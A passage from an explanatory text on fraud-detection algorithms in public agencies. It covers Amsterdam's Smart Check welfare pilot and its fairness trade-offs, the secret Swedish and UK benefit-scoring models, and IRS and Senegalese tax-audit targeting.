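Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to screen new applications, whereas Rotterdam's model ranked people already receiving the benefit. Normally a caseworker reviews each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reprinted from MIT Technology Review. Smart Check was meant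 to replace the caseworker's initial review, so that fewer people would be investigated and a larger share of investigations would find problems.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine. Like Rotterdam's model, it consists of many small trees that correct one another's errors. The crucial difference is that each tree may ask about only one feature. The algorithm grows a tiny tree on the applicant's assets, then one on the number of addresses, and so on through all the features, many times over. Because every tree about assets asks only about assets, their corrections add up to a single curve, which gives a fixed contribution for each amount. The 15 curves replace all the trees:

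*S* = *v*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₁₅(*x*₁₅)

Each *x* is a fact about the applicant and each *f* is the curve for that fact. The sum becomes a score in the same way as in Rotterdam. Amsterdam sent investigators the applications with a score above 0.56, which corresponds to a sum above 0.24.

Take an invented applicant, Daan V., with invented curves:

| Feature | Daan V. | Contribution |
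|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | +0.10 |
| Earlier application for benefits | yes | +0.30 |
| Total assets | €5,500 | +0.25 |
| Addresses on file | 4 | +0.15 |
| The other 12 features together | | −0.36 |
| **Sum** | | **0.44** |
| **Score** | | **0.61** |

As with the French score, a caseworker could read the contributions directly. Suppose three of the four addresses are clerical errors, and the curve for a single address gives −0.10. The sum drops to 0.19 and the score to 0.55, so the flag disappears. The model resembles a scorecard, except that a curve can rise and fall. For example, assets just below the legal limit could add more than assets far below it.

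None of the listed facts breaks a rule, just as Anna K.'s new bank account didn't, so Daan V. still can't tell from the table what, if anything, he did wrong.

The real features included whether a person had applied for or received benefits before, their total assets, and the number of addresses on file. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public database of government algorithms, all 15 used information about applicants' home address, housing situation, earlier benefits, assets and income. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes. If the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether the flag made sense, a second investigated, and a third made the decision.

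### A threshold set on unusual cases

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports, which also analysed Smart Check, more than half of these were labelled "investigation-worthy". In everyday practice, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that its staff had to interpret the label subjectively, so the model partly learned to reproduce their opinions.

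The difference between 50% and 7% changes what a score means. In the training data, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a 56% chance that an application deserves investigation, or odds of 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of ordinary applications deserve it and nothing else differs, the odds shrink in proportion:

1.27 × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096

That is a chance of about 9%. The city would have had to set the threshold at about 0.94 to reach a real chance of 56%. The true figures are probably less extreme, because caseworkers surely miss some applications that deserve a closer look, but a threshold of 0.56 was bound to flag too many people.

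Rotterdam's training data were distorted in the same way, with 50% in place of 21%. This didn't lead to more checks there, because the city invited a fixed number of people from the top of the list, however high their scores were.

### Four measures of fairness

Before using the model on real applicants, Amsterdam tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications that the model flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the original model:

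| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the fourth, because flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong.

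This happens because the two groups have different base rates. The percentages imply that 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applications in these data were worth investigating. The formula for the hit rate in the first section can be rearranged to give the share *f* of blameless people who get a flag. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and hit rate *h*,

*f* = *r* × *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *h*) / *h*

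If the model had achieved a recall of 50% and a hit rate of 64% for both groups, it would have flagged 25% of the blameless Dutch applicants and 42% of the blameless non-Dutch ones. As long as the base rates differ and the model makes mistakes, recall, hit rate and *f* can't all be the same for both groups.

Lighthouse Reports goes a little too far in arguing that reducing bias by one measure always increases it by another. In this case, flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants would reduce the gap by the first three measures and probably widen it only by the fourth. But some conflict is unavoidable, and mathematics can't determine which measure should take priority.

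Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly, and it considered the fourth too focused on efficiency. The choice is reasonable, since an unnecessary investigation is the main harm that a flag does to a blameless applicant. However, every measure except the first depends on the city's own judgements about who was worth investigating. If staff judged foreigners more severely, the difference between 47% and 60% is partly due to bias.

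### Reweighting and the live pilot

The first model did badly by the city's chosen measure. It was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had examined its caseworkers in the same way and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

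The team responded by reweighting the training data. Among applications labelled worth investigating, it gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from Westerners. Among the other applications, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between a non-Western nationality and being labelled worth investigating, and also the link between that label and features more common among non-Western applicants. The labels didn't change, so an application that a caseworker had wrongly judged worth investigating still counted as such, but with a different weight.

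On the test data, this almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, and according to Pulitzer Center, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But it also had side effects that the city had not looked for. The fourth measure became more unequal, and so did the treatment of full-time parents, whom the model had already wrongly flagged more often than others.

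The pilot ran for about three months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. Bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Smart Check was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than the old procedure did, while the chance that a flagged application deserved investigation barely changed.

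A threshold that was too low would explain the extra flags, and the city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The 2023 applicants may have differed from the earlier ones, or the reweighting may have been too strong for them.

Chance could also have played a part in a pilot this small. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of everyone, a 22% gap would mean that it wrongly flagged about 132 women and 108 men. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten, even if the model treated both sexes the same. The 15% is an assumption, but the pilot was too small to settle whether the model was biased against women.

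The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications in parallel, whereas Lighthouse Reports says that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If it had, the city could compare the pilot only with earlier results from different applicants.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the team could not say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it. But in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later explained that it would have been very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimates it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

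One group had opposed the project from the start. The Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, argued in March 2022 that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. (The model looked for any serious error, not only fraud, so the 3% understates what it could have found.)

### What the two cities can show

It would be wrong to conclude from these results that readable models predict better or worse than black boxes. The two cities differed in too many other ways:

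| | Rotterdam | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | Current recipients | New applicants |
| What the model predicted | A broken rule, deliberate or not | An application worth investigating |
| Inputs | 315 | 15 |
| Training cases | 12,707 | 3,400 |
| Who got a flag | Roughly the top 1,000 a year | Everyone above 0.56 |
| Compared with | Random selection | Caseworkers |
| Result | 50% more accurate | Barely any change |

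Rotterdam's result looks better only because its model was compared with a weaker baseline, random selection. Raising the hit rate by half over random selection is not hard. In the French samples, selecting on even a single condition, such as a large in-work benefit, more than doubled it. Researchers have compared both types of model on the same data, which is a much fairer test.

The number of inputs probably mattered as much as the type of model. Buszydlik and colleagues point out that with 315 inputs, even a logistic regression would be unreadable to the people it scored. Amsterdam's 15 features were few enough for outsiders to discuss one by one. The Participation Council never accepted Smart Check, but the council's objections led the city to use fewer features and to drop age. Nobody could have discussed Rotterdam's list that way. It included a language code of 0 for half the people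 in the data, and the city didn't know what the code meant.

Smart Check's main fault was that it wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants, and later more women. Nobody could have discovered this from the 15 readable curves, because nationality and sex were not among the features. Amsterdam discovered it by counting wrong flags in each group, which works just as well with a black box. Rotterdam had written code for a simpler test, which compared how often different groups received high scores, but never ran it. It did run similar checks, found that some groups were overrepresented, and kept using the model for some time afterwards.

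Checking the cities' public descriptions required access to the models and their results. Rotterdam's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, states that the algorithm did not process age or health status. In the model that the journalists obtained, age was the most important input, and other inputs recorded the number of days on which a person had physical or psychological problems. Amsterdam's entry still lists as an advantage that Smart Check can assess applications better than an employee, although the pilot found almost no improvement.

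After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose screening it had found to be biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, regretted that the city had avoided this problem. Caseworkers' decisions can't be checked the way the model's could, by printing its 15 curves or rerunning past decisions with one fact changed. The city has promised a report on human bias in its welfare checks but has postponed it several times.

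## Sweden and the United Kingdom: secret models and the fear of helping fraudsters

Journalists could experiment on Rotterdam's model because the city eventually handed it over. Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, and Britain's DWP have kept secret how their models work. Both say that fraudsters would use the details to avoid detection. Secrecy alone makes these models black boxes, because the agencies have disclosed too little for outsiders to tell whether a model is a short scorecard or a set of 500 decision trees.

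### What outsiders know of the Swedish model

Swedish parents who stay home from work with a sick child can claim temporary parental benefit. Försäkringskassan scored their applications, and a high enough score automatically started an investigation. The agency introduced such scoring in 2013, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. Försäkringskassan (2025) told the government that it had built some of its risk profiles with supervised machine learning, in which an algorithm learns from past cases with known outcomes. It ran some of the checks on parental benefit before paying, so a high score could delay a family's payment.

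Lighthouse Reports first asked about the models in October 2021 and kept asking for three years. The agency refused to disclose the inputs, the code, the number of people flagged, or whether it had trained its models on random samples. As an experiment, the journalists requested figures that the agency had already published in its annual reports. The agency refused to release those too, calling them confidential.

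In 2018 ISF, the authority that supervises Försäkringskassan, concluded that the model did not treat applicants equally. Försäkringskassan rejected that conclusion. It also refused to give the journalists access to the dataset, but ISF still had the data and released them on request.

### 1,047 cases chosen by lot

The dataset covers 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017 and includes the outcome of each investigation. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random, a control sample that outsiders rarely get alongside the cases a model selected.

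Lighthouse Reports compared four pairs of groups. In the table, 1 would mean that both groups fared the same:

| Groups compared | Selected by the model | Wrongly flagged, among people without mistakes | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign / Swedish background | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree / degree | 3.3 | 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below / above the median | 3.0 | 3 | 1.09 |

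An auditor who had only the cases the model selected could have calculated just the last column, where women fare slightly worse than men. In the random cases, women made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected about 6 in every 1,000 women and 4 in every 1,000 men. A random sample of this size could miss a difference of a few percentage points. But if women had made more mistakes, and the model had selected them for that reason, its flags against women should have been right at least as often as those against men.

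The evidence on foreign background is harder to interpret. Flags against people with a foreign background were right more often, yet people in this group who had made no mistake were 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as others who had made none. As in Amsterdam, both can happen when one group makes mistakes more often. The same pattern could also appear if staff looked harder for mistakes in some people's applications.

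Lighthouse Reports gives ratios between groups but no overall hit rate, and the agency says only that its models are more accurate than random selection. The ratios allow a rough estimate. If women and men made mistakes equally often, and *h* is the hit rate for women,

1.7 / 1.5 = (1 − *h*) / (1 − 1.08·*h*)

which gives a hit rate of about 60%. Rounding alone could move the result anywhere between 40% and 70%, and a small difference in how often women and men made mistakes would move it further. In a random sample that the agency used for its fraud estimates, 20.2% of applications contained a mistake, so the model probably did beat a lottery.

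### A fairness test that was hard to fail

After ISF's criticism, Försäkringskassan designed its own test of equal treatment. The agency first compares a group's share of the randomly selected cases with its share of the cases the model selects. The model fails this step if the group's share has doubled, halved, or changed by more than 30 percentage points. If it fails, the agency then compares the group's share of the model's cases with its share of the model's hits, and a difference of more than 10 percentage points counts as a second failure. If the model fails both steps for a group, the legal department decides whether the agency can use it anyway.

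On the 2017 data, people with a degree were the only group to fail the first step, because their share had halved, and every group passed the second. Few groups failed because the thresholds are lenient. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so their share could have fallen to 22% before they failed the first step, and the model would then have been selecting about 3.5 women for every man. The second step is no stricter. Women made up about two thirds of the model's cases, and at that share a failure would have required men's hit rate to be about 1.5 times women's.

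### Employers' records in place of a score

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. Försäkringskassan stopped using the model during the inquiry, and in November IMY closed the case without ruling on whether the model had been lawful. Försäkringskassan told Computer Weekly that it had stopped so it could assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI regulation. It had no plans to bring the model back, because employers now report absences and the agency expected these data to be fairly accurate.

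This replacement works much like rule E-07. If a father claims benefit for a day when his employer recorded him at work, the agency can explain the conflict in a letter, and he can dispute the employer's record but can't alter it himself. The agency has not published results for parental benefit, but Försäkringskassan's *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026) describes a similar check already used to find periods when an employer's payments overlap with sickness benefit.

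The agency hasn't given up risk models, though. It is also piloting risk-based selection combined with network analysis, after finding that 8% of cases or people (the report doesn't specify which) accounted for 80% of deliberate overpayments. It says the pilot has led to larger repayment demands and more police reports than its ordinary leads have.

### Britain's model for Universal Credit advances

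New Universal Credit claimants can wait up to six weeks for their first payment. Many ask for an advance, which they repay out of later payments. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in the year to March 2025, worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each. Since May 2022 a model has scored the requests before payment.

Much of what outsiders know about DWP's model for Universal Credit advances comes from freedom-of-information requests, which Currie and Spring (2025) compiled in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*. DWP's own staff built the model and trained it on past advance claims. It sends high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or declines them. The same employees also receive some low-risk requests chosen at random. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), they see no risk score and don't know that the model sent the case. This is a good safeguard against the confirmation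 bias that PwC suspected at DUO, but it also leaves the employee with no explanation of the flag.

#### Three times better than random selection

The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that the model is about three times as effective as random selection. DWP, not the auditors, made this comparison. It took random samples of high-risk and low-risk requests, combined them "in equal proportions", and found that the model's hit rate was 2.9 times the rate in the combined sample.

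That description is puzzling. If half the sample came from each group, with hit rates *h* for high-risk and *l* for low-risk requests, the ratio could never exceed 2:

*h* / ((*h* + *l*) / 2) = 2*h* / (*h* + *l*) ≤ 2

DWP probably drew the same fraction of each group, or weighted the results, so that the sample represents all requests. If so, the 2.9 is a fair comparison with random selection.

DWP does not publish the model's hit rate. The department estimates that fraud and error on advances cost between nothing and £60 million a year, or at most 7.5% of the money advanced. The model's hit rate would be about 22% if 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, and about 3% if 1% were. A "hit" here means that an employee declined the request, which is weaker evidence of fraud than a proven case.

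The direct savings are small. In December 2025 DWP told Parliament that the model had saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 declined requests. DWP argued that better controls as a whole had prevented far more fraud, but that doesn't show how much the model contributed.

#### Whom the model refers to staff

DWP's first analysis of the model in live use became public in 2024, after a freedom-of-information request. It found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. In July 2025 DWP published a fuller one:

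| Group | Compared with | Referral rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No illness reported | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 is for an unusual group that made up only 0.1% of the data, since people over 65 can normally get Universal Credit only through a partner or after moving from an older benefit. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more troubling, because the model referred them nearly three times as often and was right much less often. Fraudsters often claim to be over 25, which brings a higher payment. Auditors had earlier used this to explain a bias against older claimants, but it can't explain a difference between people of 40 and people of 60.

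DWP considers an outcome good if a group's referral rate and hit rate differ from the comparison group's in the same direction. Couples pass this test because both rates are lower than single claimants'. But if one in five flags against single claimants were correct, fewer than one in twenty against couples would be. Non-UK nationals fail the test, although flags against them were correct about as often as flags against UK nationals. Amsterdam's measure is more informative here. If fraud is rare in both groups, a legitimate applicant who was a non-UK national was about 2.3 times as likely to be checked as one who was a UK national.

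For most people the harm was probably modest. Requests that the model flagged and staff then approved took a median of one day longer. That figure excludes any legitimate claimants whom staff wrongly turned down. DWP decided to keep using the model but retrain it.

Nationality does not appear to be an input. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens living in Britain, visited the department, saw classified information, and left assured that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor (IMA, 2026). If so, the disparity must come from other variables, as it did in Amsterdam's first model, but the public can't find out which.

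DWP has since become more active but not much more open. In October 2026 a member of parliament asked how many claims its models had referred for investigation and with what results. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that no model refers claims "directly for fraud investigation", and it gave no figures. This wording does not rule out models that refer requests to other staff, as the advances model does. In November IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose existing claims for its Targeted Case Reviews.

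Those reviews could be better targeted. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that they found 20% of claims incorrect in the year to March 2025, against an expected 24%. DWP's random samples suggest that choosing claims at random would have worked about as well, though the definitions and years differ.

### The case for secrecy

Someone who invents a claim can choose every fact in it, including age and number of children, which an honest claimant can't change. If the model's weights were published, an impostor could try out answers at home until the score fell below the threshold. Advances are especially attractive to fraudsters because DWP usually pays them on the day of the request. By 2019, people were sharing instructions for advance fraud on social media. Someone can also combine individually harmless pieces of information into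 a harmful whole, which British officials call the "mosaic effect".

Secrecy can protect honest people. Suppose a model flags 1,000 requests, of which 250 are fraudulent. If half of the fraudsters learn the model's weights and change their answers to avoid being flagged, the model flags 875 requests, 125 of them fraudulent. The share of flagged requests that are fraudulent falls from 25% to 14%, while the same 750 honest people still face a check.

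### Which facts a cheat can change

This argument is convincing for facts that claimants supply themselves and nobody verifies. For many other criteria it is much weaker:

| Criterion | What a cheat would have to do | Likely effect of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified answer on a form | Give a different answer | The criterion stops working |
| Income gap above a set threshold | Stay just below the threshold | Smaller frauds, perhaps more of them |
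| Large benefit payments | Claim less | The agency saves money |
| Employer's record of days worked | Persuade the employer to lie | More accurate claims |
| Child's age in a population register | Falsify the register | Almost none |

Suppose Anna K. was hiding earnings and knew rule E-07. She could declare €1,125 a month instead of €900. Her registered €1,350 would then be exactly 20% higher, and the rule flags only larger gaps. She would be hiding €225 a month instead of €450, so publishing the rule would have halved her fraud. But someone who used to declare everything might be tempted to leave out a little. An agency could limit this by announcing that it compares declarations with payroll data while keeping the exact percentage secret. Medicare does something similar by publishing most, but not all, of its unit limits.

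Announcing the comparison might also make declarations more honest. The father who knows that his employer reports absences has a good reason not to claim for a day he worked. He would then be avoiding detection by claiming honestly, which is what the agency wants. Random checks have the same advantage, because knowing about them doesn't help anyone avoid them.

Experience with published systems is somewhat reassuring, though nobody has properly measured gaming in any of them. Medicare's edits are mostly public and still block hundreds of millions of dollars in payments a year, but they don't catch correctly coded bills for care that was never provided. Dutch ministers described DUO's criteria to parliament for years, but no study has examined whether students adapted. France published its weights only in January 2026, so it is too early to tell whether people will game them.

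### What secrecy hid

The fear that fraudsters will game a model can justify keeping some of its weights and thresholds secret, but the two agencies withheld much more. A woman in Sweden can't avoid a check by learning that the model selects women 1.5 times as often as men, and a fraudster gains little from knowing a hit rate. Försäkringskassan refused to explain how publishing such results would help anyone evade the model.

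The agency also used this argument to avoid explaining a weak estimate of fraud. It says that it wrongly pays out SEK 1.3 billion (€113 million) a year in temporary parental benefit, SEK 800 million of it because of fraud. This estimate had helped to justify both the models and the secrecy around them. Staff had checked a random sample of applications for wrongly paid days, but not for intent. The agency then counted every application with two or more wrong days as fraud. Lighthouse Reports calculated that nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes count as fraud under this rule, compared with just over 6% under a threshold of four days. When the journalists asked why the agency had chosen two days, it replied that an answer would "make it easier for those who want to commit fraud".

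DWP's refusals were inconsistent. Of the 51 requests about automated fraud detection that Currie and Spring studied, the department answered seven in full and 24 in part, refused 16, and said it did not hold the information for the other four. It refused a request for the advances model's error rate. It also refused two requests for fairness or equality analyses after completing such an analysis in February 2024, then released that analysis to someone else in August, though it could hardly have thought that the danger of releasing it depended on who asked.

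Confidential inspection is a compromise between secrecy and disclosure, since an inspector can examine the weights without publishing them. ISF's work shows that inspection can uncover a problem but may not be enough to get it fixed. Försäkringskassan dismissed ISF's finding in 2018 and was still using the model in 2025. It stopped only after journalists published the results and another authority opened an inquiry.

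### A true reason that reveals little

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) proposes a way to explain individual decisions without revealing the model. It is aimed at lenders, who want to keep their models from competitors. The method applies to readable models made of if-then rules, where meeting any one rule is enough for a rejection. Many scorecards can be converted into this form.

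The obvious explanation is the rule that applied, but it also reveals what the model would decide about everybody else who meets that rule. The method therefore adds other facts that are true of the person. If *r* is the set of conditions in the rule and *e* the set of conditions in the explanation, the explanation counts as faithful when *e* contains all of *r*:

*r* ⊆ *e*

The software looks for a few extra conditions to add to an explanation so that as few people as possible match all of it. If an earlier explanation already fits a new person, the software reuses it and so reveals nothing more.

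Suppose 4,000 people meet rule E-07. The agency could tell Anna K. that it flagged her because her registered earnings were more than 20% above her declared earnings for three months, she had not reported a change, she had moved within the past six months, and she had a new bank account. If only 60 people match all of this, the letter reveals the outcome for 60 people instead of 4,000. The explanation is true in the sense that everyone who matches it gets a flag.

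Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three sets of credit data. Simulated attackers submitted up to 2,000 invented applications and used the answers to train a copy of the model. On two of the datasets, the method's explanations usually led to less accurate copies than explanations that simply stated the rule, and on the third the difference was smaller. In some runs, the attackers learned hardly more with the method's explanations than with none. LIME's explanations were often false by comparison, since between 3% and 20% of the applicants whom the model approved also matched a LIME explanation for a rejection.

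Benefits agencies may need less protection than this, because every attempt to probe their models requires a separate claim in somebody's name. The method also has a serious drawback for claimants. Anna K.'s letter mentions her move and her bank account, although neither contributed to the flag. If she sent in an old rental contract to prove that she moved earlier, the flag would remain. Zhong and colleagues reply that the agency could have split E-07 into several narrower rules with the same overall effect, one of them for recent movers with new bank accounts. That is logically correct, but it doesn't help her identify which fact to dispute.

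The letter would also still contain the 20% threshold, hidden only by the facts around it. Nobody could have learned from such letters, however many they collected, that the Swedish model selected too many women. Showing this required counts of the people it had flagged and a random sample to compare them with.

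## Tax audits in the United States and Senegal: simple scores, machine learning and inspectors compared

Sweden's random sample was large enough to reveal a bias, but far too small to train and compare several models. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has audited tens of thousands of randomly selected tax returns, and researchers have used them to test simple and complex models on the same cases. Senegal's tax administration ran an experiment in which a simple score selected half the firms for real audits and inspectors selected the other half.

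### How the IRS scores a return

American taxpayers calculate their own tax and report it on a return. The IRS audited about 1% of individual returns in 2010 and 0.5% in 2016. It selected these returns mainly with a model that predicted who was likely to have understated their tax, according to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022). Simple rules also flagged some returns automatically, for instance because the figures contradicted each other, and a few cases came from tips.

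The IRS has used such models since the 1970s. It keeps the details confidential, but the basic method has historically been a form of linear discriminant analysis. This method starts with audited returns, divided into those that understated the tax and those that didn't. It gives each entry *x* on the return a weight *w*, chosen so that the totals of the two groups lie as far apart as possible relative to the spread within each group:

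score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*x*ₘ

The result resembles Anna K.'s scorecard before rounding, except that taxpayers can't see the weights.

The random audits come from the agency's National Research Program, in which examiners check each selected return line by line. Black and colleagues had about 71,900 of these audits from 2010 to 2014. Like the French fund's random checks, the audits avoid the problem of selective labels, but they miss some evasion by people with high incomes.

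In these audits, the share of returns that understated the tax by more than $200 rose with income, and the understated amounts were largest among the top tenth of earners. In its ordinary audits, however, the agency audited the lowest earners in 2014 at a higher rate than nearly every other group with an income below $1 million. One possible explanation was that the old-fashioned model was too crude, so Black and colleagues tested whether a better one would correct the imbalance.

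### Higher hit rates, less money

The researchers trained each model on three quarters of the random audits and tested it on the rest. Each model estimated the chance that a return understated the tax by more than $200. The researchers then simulated auditing the 0.644% of returns with the highest estimated chances. This share matches the agency's average audit rate in those years and corresponds to 1,125,000 audits a year.

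| Model | Hit rate | Unpaid tax found ($ billion a year) | Per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 87.2% | 6.07 | $5,400 |
| Logistic regression | 84.7% | 5.42 | $4,800 |
| Random forest | 96.5% | 3.05 | $2,700 |
| Boosted trees | 95.8% | 4.05 | $3,600 |

The complex models were better at their assigned task, but the simple model found twice as much money. With the random forest, about 39,000 people a year would have been audited without any substantial finding, compared with 144,000 under linear discriminant analysis.

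The models also selected different people. The random forest mostly selected people with lower-middle and middle incomes, and nobody from the top fifth. The boosted trees also mostly selected people in the middle. Under linear discriminant analysis, the chance of an audit rose roughly in line with income, as it would if the agency knew in advance who owed the most. The crude model therefore doesn't seem to explain why the IRS audited so many poor people, and a more accurate one would have moved audits further away from the rich.

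Black and colleagues suggest that mistakes are easier to predict on lower-income people's returns. A flexible model can find small groups of returns that nearly all contain errors, even if the errors are modest. Errors on high earners' returns are harder to predict, so fewer of these returns reach a 95% predicted probability of error, although the sums at stake are much larger.

### Whether tax is missing, and how much

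Two invented taxpayers show the effect. Rosa D. earns $22,000 and claims a tax credit for a nephew who may not live with her. Victor H. earns $400,000 from a consulting business and deducts a lot of travel expenses.

| | Rosa D. | Victor H. |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the return understates the tax | 90% | 40% |
| Average amount if it does | $1,500 | $30,000 |
| Expected amount | $1,350 | $12,000 |
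| Cost of the audit | $50 | $2,000 |
| Expected amount per dollar spent | $27 | $6 |

A model that predicts whether tax is missing ranks people by the first row and puts Rosa D. ahead. A model that predicts how much is missing ranks them by the third, where Victor H. is far ahead:

expected amount = (chance of an underpayment) × (average amount if there is one)

Auditing 100 people like Rosa D. would find underpaid tax in 90 cases, totaling $135,000. Auditing 100 people like Victor H. would find $1.2 million in 40 cases and nothing in the other 60.

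When Black and colleagues trained a random forest to predict the amount, it found $10.22 billion, more than three times as much as before, and selected many more people with high incomes. The hit rate fell from 96.5% to 76.7%, so about 262,000 people a year would have had a fruitless audit instead of 39,000. Whether the extra $7 billion justifies 223,000 more fruitless audits is a political question, and an agency that judges its models by hit rate alone would overlook it.

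The researchers also tried to directly correct the forest's tendency to select people with lower incomes, by training it to catch the same share of underpayers in every income group. This worked much less well than changing what the model predicted. It cut the tax found to $0.69 billion, and the forest still selected too few people with the highest incomes.

This complicates any estimate of what a simple score costs. The researchers didn't train a simple model to predict amounts, but they did raise the threshold for what counts as an underpayment, which pushes a model towards larger sums:

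| What the model predicts | Linear discriminant analysis ($ billion found) | Random forest ($ billion found) |
|---|---|---|
| Underpayment above $200 | 6.07 | 3.05 |
| Underpayment above $1,000 | 6.3 | 4.92 |
| Underpayment above $5,000 | 7.52 | 6.48 |
| Underpayment above $10,000 | 9.0 | 10.1 |
| The amount itself | not tested | 10.22 |

The simple model found more money at every threshold except the highest. Its best result, $9.0 billion, is 12% below the forest's best. Changing the target made a much bigger difference, raising the forest's yield from about $3 billion to $10 billion.

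The 12% is a rough figure. A quarter of the 71,900 returns is about 18,000, and 0.644% of those is a little over a hundred, though the exact number depends on how many taxpayers each return represents. A few very large underpayments could change the order. The appendix with the threshold results also contains errors. One row appears to add the cost of the audits to the revenue instead of subtracting it.

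### Cheap audits by letter

Rosa D. again ranks ahead of Victor H. in the last two rows of the taxpayers' table. The IRS checks many claims like hers by mail, while someone like Victor H. is more likely to be audited in person. Black and colleagues estimate that audits in the highest income group cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones.

They therefore repeated the comparison with a fixed budget of $125 million a year and selected returns by expected result per dollar spent. Postal audits are cheap, so this budget covers many of them. Linear discriminant analysis, the simple model, found $18.8 billion, within 11% of the best result. The forest that predicted whether tax was missing found $19.0 billion, and the forest that predicted amounts found $21.1 billion. But all three models selected almost only people with low incomes.

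Part of this apparent efficiency arises because the IRS concludes that a return was wrong if the taxpayer doesn't answer its letter, much as Michigan's system did with unanswered questionnaires. Black and colleagues cite a study of postal audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. In up to 75% of these audits, the IRS found against the taxpayer because it received no reply or an insufficient one, or because the post office couldn't deliver the letter. Some of those people were probably entitled to the credit.

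Their cost figures are also incomplete, because they cover only the examiners' time. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) used the agency's detailed internal accounts and reached the opposite conclusion about where to spend money. They estimate that an additional dollar spent on auditing the top tenth by income brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people with below-median incomes.

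The IRS must also decide which kind of missing tax to look for. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it doesn't know taxpayers' race. Among Earned Income Tax Credit claimants, Elzayn and colleagues attribute much of the disparity to a policy decision to prioritize overclaimed refundable credits, which the government pays out even to people who owe no tax.

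The researchers calculated what would happen if the selection algorithm looked for all underreported tax instead of only overclaimed credits, with the same number of credit claimants audited. Black taxpayers would make up a smaller share of those audited. Examiners would spend less time on whether a child or nephew qualifies and more on business income and deductions. Each audit would cost more, but the audits would uncover more unpaid tax. Publishing the model's weights might not have revealed that the choice of target was the problem, because the weights could be sensible for a model that predicts overclaimed credits.

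### A score built by hand in Senegal

Until 2018, Senegal's tax inspectors chose all the firms they audited. They had some rules of thumb, such as leaving out firms with low turnover or a recent audit, but no formula. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022) worked with the tax administration to develop a score as an alternative, which they describe in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale*.

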